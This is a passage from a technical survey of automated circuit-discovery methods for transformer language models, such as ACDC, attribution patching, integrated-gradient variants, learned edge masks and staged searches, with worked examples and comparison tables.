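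A model's weights can reveal components that a set of test prompts would never activate. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied first-layer heads in GPT-2 small for which the denominator that turns attention scores into attention weights stays stable across similar text. Measuring these denominators on a single sample text lets researchers approximate the heads' combined output as a simple weighted summary of the surrounding words. Using this approximation and the model's weights, the paper identified hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the general context, including some that were inactive throughout the sample.

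### Screening by joint activity

Another way to narrow the search is to look for components that tend to be active on the same inputs. This takes little compute, because one set of ordinary runs is enough to measure the activity of every component. But components can be active together without working together, for example because they respond to the same feature of the input.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested how often such groups are real circuits. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded how sharply every head focused its attention at one chosen token, and marked the head as active if its focus was above its own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each pair of heads was associated after accounting for the other heads, and a clustering algorithm to group the heads by these associations.

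Xu then removed the most promising group of heads and compared the damage with that from removing each of five random sets of the same size. Xu calls this a closure test. The table shows the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, so a positive number means the model got worse.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
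| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural (selected inputs) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

The first four groups passed, though Xu rates the 25-head group as only a weak pass. The two results on artificial text (repeated sequences) are less convincing than the others. OLMo 1B predicted the right token only 1% of the time before Xu removed any heads, so its accuracy could hardly fall further. On natural text, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B cut its accuracy from 28% to 10%. Removing the nine heads from Pythia 1B barely changed the loss but lowered the correct token's score by 3.0, far more than random removals did.

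OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the 64 alternative MLP blocks in each layer. On natural text, its heads showed no meaningful grouping at first. Xu then sorted the inputs into four sets by their route through the model, and in one set a group of heads emerged that was much clearer than random sorting would explain. But removing those heads improved the model's predictions, both on that set and on the rest, so they didn't form a circuit for the behaviour even though the statistical pattern was real.

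Measuring joint activity can also miss real circuits. Xu measured every head at the same token, but in the induction task a previous-token head acts at an earlier position than the induction head. A measurement at one position may therefore show no association between two heads that depend on each other.

In *progress report 2* (2022), Nathan Helm-Burger traced which MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL mattered in different contexts. He planned to cluster them by connecting neurons that mattered for the same tokens and dividing the resulting graph into groups. Later in the project, he added random noise to clusters associated with particular topics, such as athletes, each containing about 2 to 3% of the neurons in every layer. Adding more noise made predictions worse, but disrupting the athlete cluster harmed predictions about athletes no more than predictions about artists or companies.

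## How do automated methods search the connections that remain?

Automated methods search the remaining connections in three main ways: removing them one at a time, ranking them all by a quick estimate of their importance, or training an on/off switch for each. These methods can start from a list that a screen has already shortened or from the full graph, which has 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small.

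### ACDC: removing connections one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the greedy loop to connections. The researcher first runs the model on corrupted prompts and stores the activations. The search then goes as follows.

1. Start with every connection in place, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and list the connections into it, with those from the latest layers first.
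3. Remove one connection by giving the receiver the value that the sender had on the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
4. If this moves the output further from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. After trying every connection on the list, go on to the next component.

The condition in step 4 is

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where G is the full model, H is the graph before the removal, H′ is the graph after it, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, averaged over the prompts.

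ACDC saves time by working backwards. Once it has removed every connection out of a head, nothing that enters the head can affect the output, so it can remove the connections into that head without testing them. This is presumably why Khadka, who ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, needed only 3,401 to 19,940 runs of the model for each behaviour.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 to the divergence would add 1 in total, while on IOI, guessing between the two names at random gives a divergence of only about 0.69. Researchers therefore try several thresholds and check the circuit that each one produces.

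In its best-known result, on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belong to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they include all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the hand-found circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC left out about three-quarters of them. Some of the omitted connections may be unnecessary, because the reconstruction joins every member of one group to every member of the next.

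Given 50 IOI prompts from a single template, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The run used a simplified graph in which each head has one input instead of three, and it took eight minutes on one GPU. A run with a much lower threshold kept 443 connections and recovered the Negative Name Movers, but it also included several heads outside those 26. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC missed the Negative Name Movers at every threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference.

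### How much ACDC depends on its settings

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured how well it separated the connections of known circuits from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. (They scored the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so a value below 0.5 needn't mean worse than guessing.)

| Task | Value given to removed connections | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
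| IOI | From corrupted prompts | KL divergence | 0.869 |
| IOI | From corrupted prompts | Logit difference | 0.589 |
| IOI | Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | From corrupted prompts | KL divergence | 0.853 |
| Greater-Than | From corrupted prompts | Probability difference | 0.461 |
| Reversing a list | From corrupted prompts | Squared error | 0.200 |
| Reversing a list | Zero | Squared error | 1.000 |

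The last two rows come from a small transformer that researchers compiled from a known program, so they know the right circuit exactly. Using zeros worked perfectly on this transformer and using corrupted inputs failed, but corrupted prompts worked far better than zeros on IOI.

The 68-connection result used the probability difference (the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones), the metric that scored only 0.461 across all thresholds. It therefore shows what ACDC can do at a good setting. Researchers studying a new behaviour have no hand-found circuit they can use to judge which setting is good, although they can still measure faithfulness.

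The order of testing also matters. On an induction task in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested the heads of each layer in increasing numerical order, although the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Their toy model of an OR gate shows how this can happen. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP block computes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b),

which is 1 if either head is active. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other one keeps the output at 1, and then has to keep the other.

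### Edge attribution patching: ranking by gradients

ACDC is slow because every test needs another run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues proposed later in 2023, estimates the results of all the tests at once. It applies attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had developed for interpretability, to connections. Researchers had used a similar formula in 2019 to decide which attention heads to prune.

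The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. If a function f has slope f′(a) at the point a, then for a small step δ,

f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)δ.

Here the function is the metric L, the point is the value e that a connection carries on the original prompt, and the step takes it to the corrupted value e*. Both values are vectors, so the slope becomes a gradient and the product becomes a dot product:

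L(e*) − L(e) ≈ (e* − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The right-hand side is the connection's attribution score. Suppose the sender's output changes by (0.5, −1.0) between the two prompts, and the gradient is (2.0, 0.4). The score is 0.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.6, so replacing this connection's value should raise the metric by about 0.6.

At first sight this needs a separate gradient for each connection. But a component's input is the sum of everything that its connections carry, so a small change in any of them has the same effect as the same change in the sum. Every connection into a component therefore has the same gradient, which is the gradient at that component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough:

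- A forward pass on the original prompt and another on the corrupted prompt give the change in each sender's output. GPT-2 small has 157 senders.
- A backward pass on the original prompt gives the gradient at each receiving input. There are 445 of these: three for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the output.

Each of the 32,491 scores is then a dot product of one change and one gradient. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, sorts the connections by absolute score and keeps the top k.

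EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its metric. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the original prompt with nothing removed, so the gradient and every score are zero too. Syed and colleagues instead used task metrics such as the logit difference.

EAP recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although it estimated the effects of patching poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important connections come near the top. On IOI, only six connections outside the circuit found by hand had scores beyond ±0.25.

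EAP mostly gave high scores to the last steps of the IOI circuit. Connections out of the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers had scores well away from zero, while those out of the Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition heads clustered around zero. A short list of top-scoring connections could therefore include the heads that write the answer but leave out much of what determines which name they write. EAP does have the advantage of ranking by absolute score, so it can keep components that work against the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers.

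### A zero gradient at an important connection

The Taylor estimate fails when the step is large and the slope changes along the way. Consider a head that divides its attention between "Mary" and "John". If s is its attention score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", the share of its attention on "Mary" is

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose we use this share as our metric, and one connection determines s. s is 8 on the original prompt and −8 on a corrupted prompt with the names swapped. Patching the connection reduces the share from 0.9997 to 0.0003, a change of −0.999, so the head's choice of name depends entirely on this connection.

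The slope of σ at 8 is 0.000335, because the attention is already almost entirely on "Mary" and raising s further barely changes it. EAP therefore gives the connection a score of −16 × 0.000335 = −0.005. A connection with a true effect of 0.01 would rank above it.

### Integrated gradients

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs instead of using one point. With m steps, the score is

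(e* − e) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, evaluated at 1/m, 2/m, …, m/m of the way from the corrupted input to the original.

In the attention example, five steps give these slopes:

| s | −4.8 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of σ | 0.008 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |

The average slope is 0.059, and the score is −16 × 0.059 = −0.95, close to the true effect of −0.999.

Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps for an accurate result, but any number above two was enough to find faithful circuits on the three tasks they tested. EAP-IG's scores don't closely match the measured effects of patching, so the method is better at choosing a set of connections than at measuring the effect of each one.

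Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *EAP-GP* that some of the five steps contribute little. In the attention example, the two middle points supply 94% of the total, and the other three lie where the curve is nearly flat. For a connection in the IOI circuit, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path.

EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the original activation, and each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. EAP-GP rescales each step so that a small gradient doesn't stall the path. The attention example has only one dimension, so the path can't avoid the flat regions there. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, which give it room to go around such regions.

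The table compares the three methods on GPT-2 small when each keeps 2.5% of the connections, or about 812.

| Method | IOI: faithfulness | IOI: time | Greater-Than: faithfulness | Greater-Than: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 13 seconds | 96.3% | 12 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 50 seconds | 97.6% | 44 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 233 seconds | 99.8% | 211 seconds |

The three methods matched the hand-found IOI circuit about equally well, despite the large gain on that task. On Greater-Than, EAP-GP matched the hand-found circuit better than the other two. Going beyond five steps took more computation but sometimes reduced faithfulness, and keeping more connections sometimes reduced it too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ranking by absolute score brings in connections that harm performance.

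The researchers also report that because EAP scores each connection separately, it often kept connections out of a head but none into it. They deleted these dead-end heads before testing. When EAP kept 1% of the connections or fewer, this could delete the whole circuit, which then scored zero.

### Detecting unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the fast estimate but add a check on its accuracy. They include the next term of the Taylor expansion:

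L(e + δ) − L(e) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the step, g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. They don't have to compute the whole matrix, since one extra backward pass gives the product Hδ. Their reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A score well below 1 means the simple estimate is probably sound.

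For the connection in the attention example, the first term is −0.005 and the second is −0.043. This gives a reliability score of 8, so the check would flag it as unreliable. Adding the second term gives only −0.048, which is still far too small because the step is too long for two terms. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the step into shorter ones and corrects each in turn. With five shorter steps, the estimate is −0.95.

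One proposed method scores every component quickly, flags the unreliable scores and corrects only those. On Llama 3.1 8B, five-step correction cut the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would take an estimated 25 GPU-days per task at this size, presumably because it is applied to one component at a time, whereas EAP-IG moves the whole input at once.

Earlier corrections addressed the nonlinearity of the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises later, as the rest of the network responds to the patch. In a test on MLP neurons, a correction that used only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. RelP, another recent method, changes the rules of the backward pass instead.

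### Edge Pruning: learning a mask

Bhaskar and colleagues turned the search into a training problem in 2024. Their method, Edge Pruning, freezes the model's weights and gives each connection a mask value z between 0 and 1. The receiver then gets

z × (original value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

When a connection's mask z is 1, the connection is in the circuit, and when z is 0, patching has replaced it completely. Values in between don't correspond to a circuit, but they make the output change smoothly with z, so gradient descent can adjust all the masks together. Edge Pruning learns masks over connections, whereas an older method that Conmy and colleagues had already adapted learns them over whole components.

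Without a penalty, training would leave every connection on, since the full model matches itself perfectly. The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = KL divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the share of connections that are off and t is a target for that share. Training raises t gradually, and it adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the pressure when s falls behind. Random noise in the masks and a step that clips them to the range from 0 to 1 push many of them to exactly 0 or 1. At the end, the researcher rounds the rest, for example at 0.5.

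Bhaskar and colleagues also needed a second set of masks because it was hard to reach very small circuits by training connection masks alone. Each mask in this second set belongs to one sending component and can switch off all of its outgoing connections at once.

On IOI prompts from 30 templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's connections that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The gap was much smaller on simpler tasks, such as IOI with one template. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

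CodeLlama-13B was a much larger test. The two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions have 1,041 and 1,464 connections, out of 3.88 million.

| Prompt | Full model: accuracy | Circuit: accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits are nearly as accurate as the model, but they give a different answer on about one prompt in ten, so the circuits and the model must make some of their mistakes on different prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues managed to interpret only a small region of one circuit, because even a thousand connections are hard for people to understand.

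Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory. In an ordinary run, all later components read the same running sum of earlier outputs. With masks, each component receives its own mixture of those outputs, so the program has to store each one separately. The CodeLlama search took 32 H100 GPUs.

DiscoGP (2025) prunes individual weights as well as connections. Masking only connections leaves each component whole, so a circuit that uses one MLP block of GPT-2 small still includes all 3,072 of its neurons. Pruning weights can remove the parts of the block that the behaviour doesn't need. But GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, compared with 32,491 connections, and with so many weights to keep or remove, learning a mask may come close to training a new model.

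Even masks over whole components can find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small model so that it no longer performed induction, then searched it for circuits that would reproduce the original model's predictions. A sound method should find none. When they replaced removed components with zeros, both learned masks and gradient ranking got somewhat closer to the original predictions. Learned masks also did so to some extent when the replacements were corrupted activations. ACDC was less prone to this error.

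### Reinforcement learning

All these methods start again for every behaviour. MechRL, which Khadka published in 2026, instead trains one agent to search for circuits in general. The agent starts with the 3,000 connections of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest for a behaviour. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all the remaining connections out of one component, or stop. After each removal, one run of the model measures the circuit's faithfulness f, and the agent's reward is the change in

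w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of connections left and τ is now the target faithfulness. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second penalises any shortfall from the target. Because λ is large compared with w, the agent gains little by sacrificing faithfulness to make the circuit smaller.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation, then tested it on seven new behaviours. Without further training, it reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.83 on a simple syllogism. Brief extra training raised faithfulness on the syllogism to 0.92 and cut its circuit from 1,175 connections to 290.

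The table compares circuits with a target faithfulness of 0.9. For EAP-IG, it gives the version that ranks connections by their effect on the logit difference.

| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: model runs | EAP-IG: connections | MechRL: connections | MechRL: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
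| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 2,539 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Target not reached | 290 | 2,446 |
| Capital of a country | Target not reached | 5,171 | Target not reached | Target not reached (0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC is the oldest method here, but it found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka compared in a small model. MechRL's figures also leave out about 600,000 runs to train the agent and 40,000 more to adapt it to each new behaviour. Khadka claims only that an agent can learn to search for circuits and apply that skill to new behaviours, not that MechRL saves computation.

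The agent's choices also show that gradient rankings can undervalue connections a behaviour needs. Between 30 and 50% of the connections the agent kept ranked too low to appear in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, and removing them reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. However, the agent can't recover connections outside the initial 3,000. Khadka excluded induction from the study because a faithful circuit for it required a list of about 16,000 connections.

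### Time and faithfulness

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on the same GPU, using IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's connections. The figures in brackets are KL divergences from the full model, so lower is better.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours (0.92) | 11.3 hours (0.88) | Too slow to run |
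| EAP | 21 seconds (3.47) | 43 seconds (3.66) | 3.4 hours (3.78) |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes (0.25) | 49 minutes (0.22) | 51 minutes (0.20) |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the number of prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. EAP doesn't improve with more prompts, so there is little reason to run it on 100,000. The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG, which is usually more faithful than EAP.

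EAP does much worse than ACDC here, although Syed and colleagues had found it better overall. Syed and colleagues counted how many connections of a hand-found circuit each method recovered, while Bhaskar and colleagues measured how closely the predictions of each method's circuit matched the model's. A method can recover most of a known circuit and still miss a connection that the behaviour requires.

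The gap in running time between ACDC and EAP grows with model size. CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many connections as GPT-2 small, and each run takes roughly 110 times as much computation. If ACDC's running time scales with both, its 5.2 hours would become about eight years. EAP needs the same number of passes regardless of the number of connections, so its 21 seconds would become about 40 minutes.

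### What each method assumes about interactions

The methods also handle interacting components differently. ACDC tests each connection after earlier removals, so it detects interactions with connections already removed but not with those still untested. EAP scores each connection as if everything else will stay in place. EAP-IG does too, but averages over states in which all the activations are partway to their corrupted values. Edge Pruning adjusts all its masks together, so each mask's gradient depends on the current values of the others.

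The table shows what this means for three simple pairs of components, A and B. Every component has the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is max(0, A + B − 1) in the AND case, min(1, A + B) in the OR case (the same function as in Conmy and colleagues' toy model), and A − B + C in the cancelling case.

| Method | AND | OR | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Keeps both | Keeps one, depending on the order | Keeps both |
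| EAP | Scores both | Gives both a score of zero | Scores both |
| EAP-IG | Scores both | Scores both | Scores both |
| Learned masks | Keep both | Tend to keep one | Can remove both |

Conmy and colleagues tested the OR case. ACDC kept one of the two heads, a gradient ranking kept neither, and learned masks kept one along with some irrelevant components. The other entries follow from the formulas.

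EAP-IG gives both A and B in the OR pair nonzero scores because it moves them from 0 to 1 together. In the first part of the path, their sum is still below 1 and both have a slope of 1. With five steps, each gets a score of −0.4, although patching either one alone has no effect. EAP-IG may find spare mechanisms that single patching would miss, but the score doesn't show whether the pair is an OR, since the inputs of an AND pair also get equal scores, of −0.6 each.

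The penalty that makes learned masks drop one member of an OR pair also helps them remove cancelling pairs. Because A and B cancel each other, training can lower their masks together without changing the output, and C remains.

Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't account for interactions, because it treats each component as if it were the only one patched. Extending it to pairs would take a number of calculations that grows with the square of the number of parts. For the connections in GPT-2 small, that would be about a billion calculations.

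## What is gained and lost by searching in stages, from coarse to fine?

A staged search tests large units with little compute, then uses the results to decide where to run a more compute-intensive test on small ones. A researcher might patch each MLP block as a whole, pick out the few blocks that affect the behaviour, and test single neurons only in those. This can save a lot of compute because models have far more small units than large ones. The models that Li and Subramani studied have roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many components at the level of neurons as at the level of heads and MLP blocks.

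The risk is that later stages never look at anything an earlier stage has discarded.

### The neuron behind the word "an"

In a simple example, a hackathon team wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The model has to choose before it produces the next word, so something in it must predict whether that word will start with a vowel. The team used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers with 5,120 MLP neurons each. The prompt was a sentence about picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the team changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred "a".

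The search had two stages.

1. The team ran the lemon prompt and restored one layer's activation at a time to its value on the apple prompt. They measured how much of the original difference between the scores of "an" and "a" came back. Two MLP blocks stood out, in layers 0 and 31. They set layer 0 aside because GPT-2 is known to need it for almost everything.
2. They repeated the test on each neuron in layer 31. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference.

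If we count only MLP blocks and neurons, this takes 36 + 5,120 = 5,156 tests. Testing every neuron in the model would take 184,320, about 36 times as many. At 1,000 tests a second, the staged search takes about five seconds and the full search about three minutes, so the first stage saves little time when searching for single neurons. It saves much more when searching for pairs, because layer 31 contains 13 million pairs of neurons and the whole model contains 17 billion, about 1,300 times as many.

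Other evidence supports the result. The neuron's output weights closely match the model's encoding of "an", and in ordinary text it is most active just before that word. But the neuron only performs the last step, raising the score of "an". The first stage had also pointed to attention in layer 26, where information about the apple seems to reach the final token, but the team didn't follow this up and acknowledged that they hadn't fully answered their original question.

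### How much the first stage saves

The saving is larger for connections, because discarding a layer removes every pairing that includes it. If the first stage keeps six of GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers, only 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 of the 1,128 layer pairings remain. This cuts the number of neuron pairs to test by a factor of about 75, from 46 billion to 614 million. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take a week instead of a year and a half.

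Adding an intermediate stage saves far more. Suppose the researcher tests the neurons in the six layers one at a time and keeps 200, spread evenly across the layers.

| Stage | What the researcher tests | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 MLP blocks, keeping 6 | 48 |
| 2 | 38,400 neurons in those blocks, keeping 200 | 38,400 |
| 3 | Connections between the 200 neurons | About 17,000 |

The whole search now takes about 55,000 tests, or less than a minute. But it assumes that six layers are enough and that a neuron that matters in combination also shows an effect when tested alone.

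### What the first stage can throw away

Suppose the first stage patches one layer at a time with values from corrupted prompts, and discards any layer whose patching changes the average margin between the right and wrong answers by less than 0.5. In this invented example, every layer falls below that threshold, so the first stage would discard them all.

| Layer | What its neurons contribute to the margin | Average effect of patching the layer | Result of discarding it |
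|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One adds 2 and another subtracts 2, on every prompt | 0 | The margin stays the same, but two active neurons are missing from the explanation |
| 20 | One adds 2 on half the prompts, and another subtracts 2 on the other half | 0 | The margin is wrong by 2 on every prompt |
| 30 and 31 | A neuron in either layer can supply the same 2 | 0 for each layer | The margin falls by 2 once both are gone |

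The researcher can easily avoid the mistake with layer 20 by taking the absolute value of the effect on each prompt before averaging, which gives 2 instead of 0. Layers 30 and 31 back each other up, so restoring the clean activations of either one in a corrupted run would reveal its effect.

No test on layer 10 as a whole can reveal its two neurons. Missing them doesn't matter if the goal is to find the smallest faithful circuit, but it leaves out part of what the model computes. The resulting circuit may also fail on new prompts that activate only one of the two neurons.

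Layer 31 of GPT-2 Large shows a mild version of this. Restoring the whole layer recovered 49% of the difference, slightly less than restoring neuron 892 alone, so the other 5,119 neurons had a small negative effect overall. If that effect had been stronger, the first stage would have skipped the layer that contains the "an" neuron.

Discarding a necessary layer in the first stage can't be corrected later, whereas keeping a useless one only wastes some time in the next stage. This is a good reason to set a generous threshold that keeps borderline layers.

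The same problem arises when the first stage is a quick estimate instead of a test on larger units. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) ranks components with gradients, then patches the top ones to check them. Some shortcut is necessary in large models. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token. Patching the top-ranked components removes false positives, but it doesn't recover important components that the ranking put near the bottom.

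Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. One is saturated attention, which leaves the gradient close to zero. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundred times too small. To prevent this, they recalculate the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

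They also propose checking the components that the screen discards by patching random subsets of them and seeing whether the output changes. This can work even for neurons that cancel each other out, because if each component has a 50% chance of being in a subset, about half of the subsets will contain exactly one member of a given cancelling pair.

### Screening heads before path patching

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tried FLAP, a method from model compression, as the first stage. FLAP is a pruning method, which means it deletes parts of a model to reduce the compute needed to run it. It scores attention heads by their weights and typical activations, which takes only a few runs of the model. But it tends to delete heads that matter only for a particular task, because it measures how active a head is, not whether its activity depends on the information the task requires.

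Andersen and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive version of FLAP, which scored heads by how much their activations differ between the original and corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, they compared both versions with circuits found by path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues had used by hand. When keeping just enough heads to match those circuits' performance, ordinary FLAP discarded an average of 45% of the model's heads and the contrastive version 68%. Both kept about 86% of the heads in the reference circuits. On a task about gendered pronouns, the contrastive version kept 38 heads, including every head in the reference circuit, while ordinary FLAP kept 87.

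Neither version found circuits as small as path patching did, so the final method uses them only as a first stage. It keeps every head that either version selects and runs path patching on those heads. This cut the number of heads by 56% on average and the running time by 60 to 93%. The time falls by more than the number of heads because path patching tests pairs of heads, and keeping 44% of the heads leaves about 19% of the pairs.

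The search still loses any head that both scores miss, and 14% of the reference heads is a lot for either score to miss alone. However, the reference circuits are an imperfect standard. On the Python documentation task, the contrastive version found a circuit that performed better than the reference circuit while containing fewer of the reference heads.

### HAP: a shortlist followed by a learned mask

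The same idea works for connections. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) presents HAP, a method that combines EAP's fast ranking with the slower learned masks of Edge Pruning.

1. Score every connection with EAP.
2. Discard the connections with the lowest scores, using a deliberately low threshold.
3. Run Edge Pruning on the connections that remain, and use their EAP scores to set the starting values of the masks.

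The test used the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, and each method kept about 6% of the connections. Accuracy here means agreement with the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | Not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
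| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and lost little accuracy. It also kept all four S-Inhibition heads, some of which EAP drops when it is used alone to find a small circuit. In HAP, these heads only need to score high enough to pass a lenient first cut, and the learned masks then determine whether they stay in the circuit.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour in one small model. Gu and colleagues say they haven't optimised the threshold, so it is unclear how short the shortlist could become before it excluded the S-Inhibition heads. They also don't separate the effect of the shortlist from that of the better starting values, so either could account for most of the time saved.

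Starting values don't rule out any connections. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a method that uses gradient scores only to set the initial masks, for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. A connection with a misleadingly low score starts at a disadvantage, but training can still bring it back. Such scores can be unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* notes that some connections score positively on one example of a task and negatively on another.

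*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) proposes training a second neural network to predict which groups of components at each level belong to the circuit, then searching inside the promising groups. This network would learn from examples of correct circuits, taken from exhaustive searches of small models or from human experts. If those examples leave out backup components, the network may learn to leave them out too.

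### Learning masks for blocks, heads and neurons together

Haider and colleagues avoid a separate first stage by searching at every level at once. They give a mask to each attention block, MLP block, head and neuron, and train all the masks together. GPT-2 small has about 55,000 of these masks, which work much as they do in Edge Pruning. After training, switching off a block also switches off everything inside it.

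This uses much less memory than masking connections, because all later layers can still read the same running sum.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |
| Masks at several levels | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |

(EAP's figure is so high because it loaded the whole dataset as a single batch, so smaller batches should reduce it.)

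The method also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. The table below gives the sizes of the circuits it found, summed from the layer-by-layer results. The last column is the number of pairs of MLP layers that a later search for connections between neurons would have to cover.

| Model and behaviour | Heads kept | MLP blocks kept | MLP neurons kept | Pairings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 34 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 9,735 of 36,864 | 15 of 66 |
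| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 32 of 144 | 3 of 12 | 3,291 of 36,864 | 3 of 66 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 9 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 3,366 of 36,864 | 15 of 66 |
| GPT-2 XL, IOI | 260 of 1,200 | 34 of 48 | 83,706 of 307,200 | 561 of 1,128 |
| GPT-2 XL, pronouns | 64 of 1,200 | 21 of 48 | 20,213 of 307,200 | 210 of 1,128 |
| GPT-2 XL, Greater-Than | 100 of 1,200 | 24 of 48 | 73,189 of 307,200 | 276 of 1,128 |
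| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 92 of 1,024 | 23 of 32 | 93,803 of 458,752 | 253 of 496 |

None of the GPT-2 XL circuits comes close to fitting in six MLP layers. For IOI, choosing layers first would only halve the number of pairings, instead of cutting it by a factor of 75. These circuits may not be the smallest possible, so a more concentrated one could exist, but they are a reason not to assume that a behaviour is confined to a few layers.

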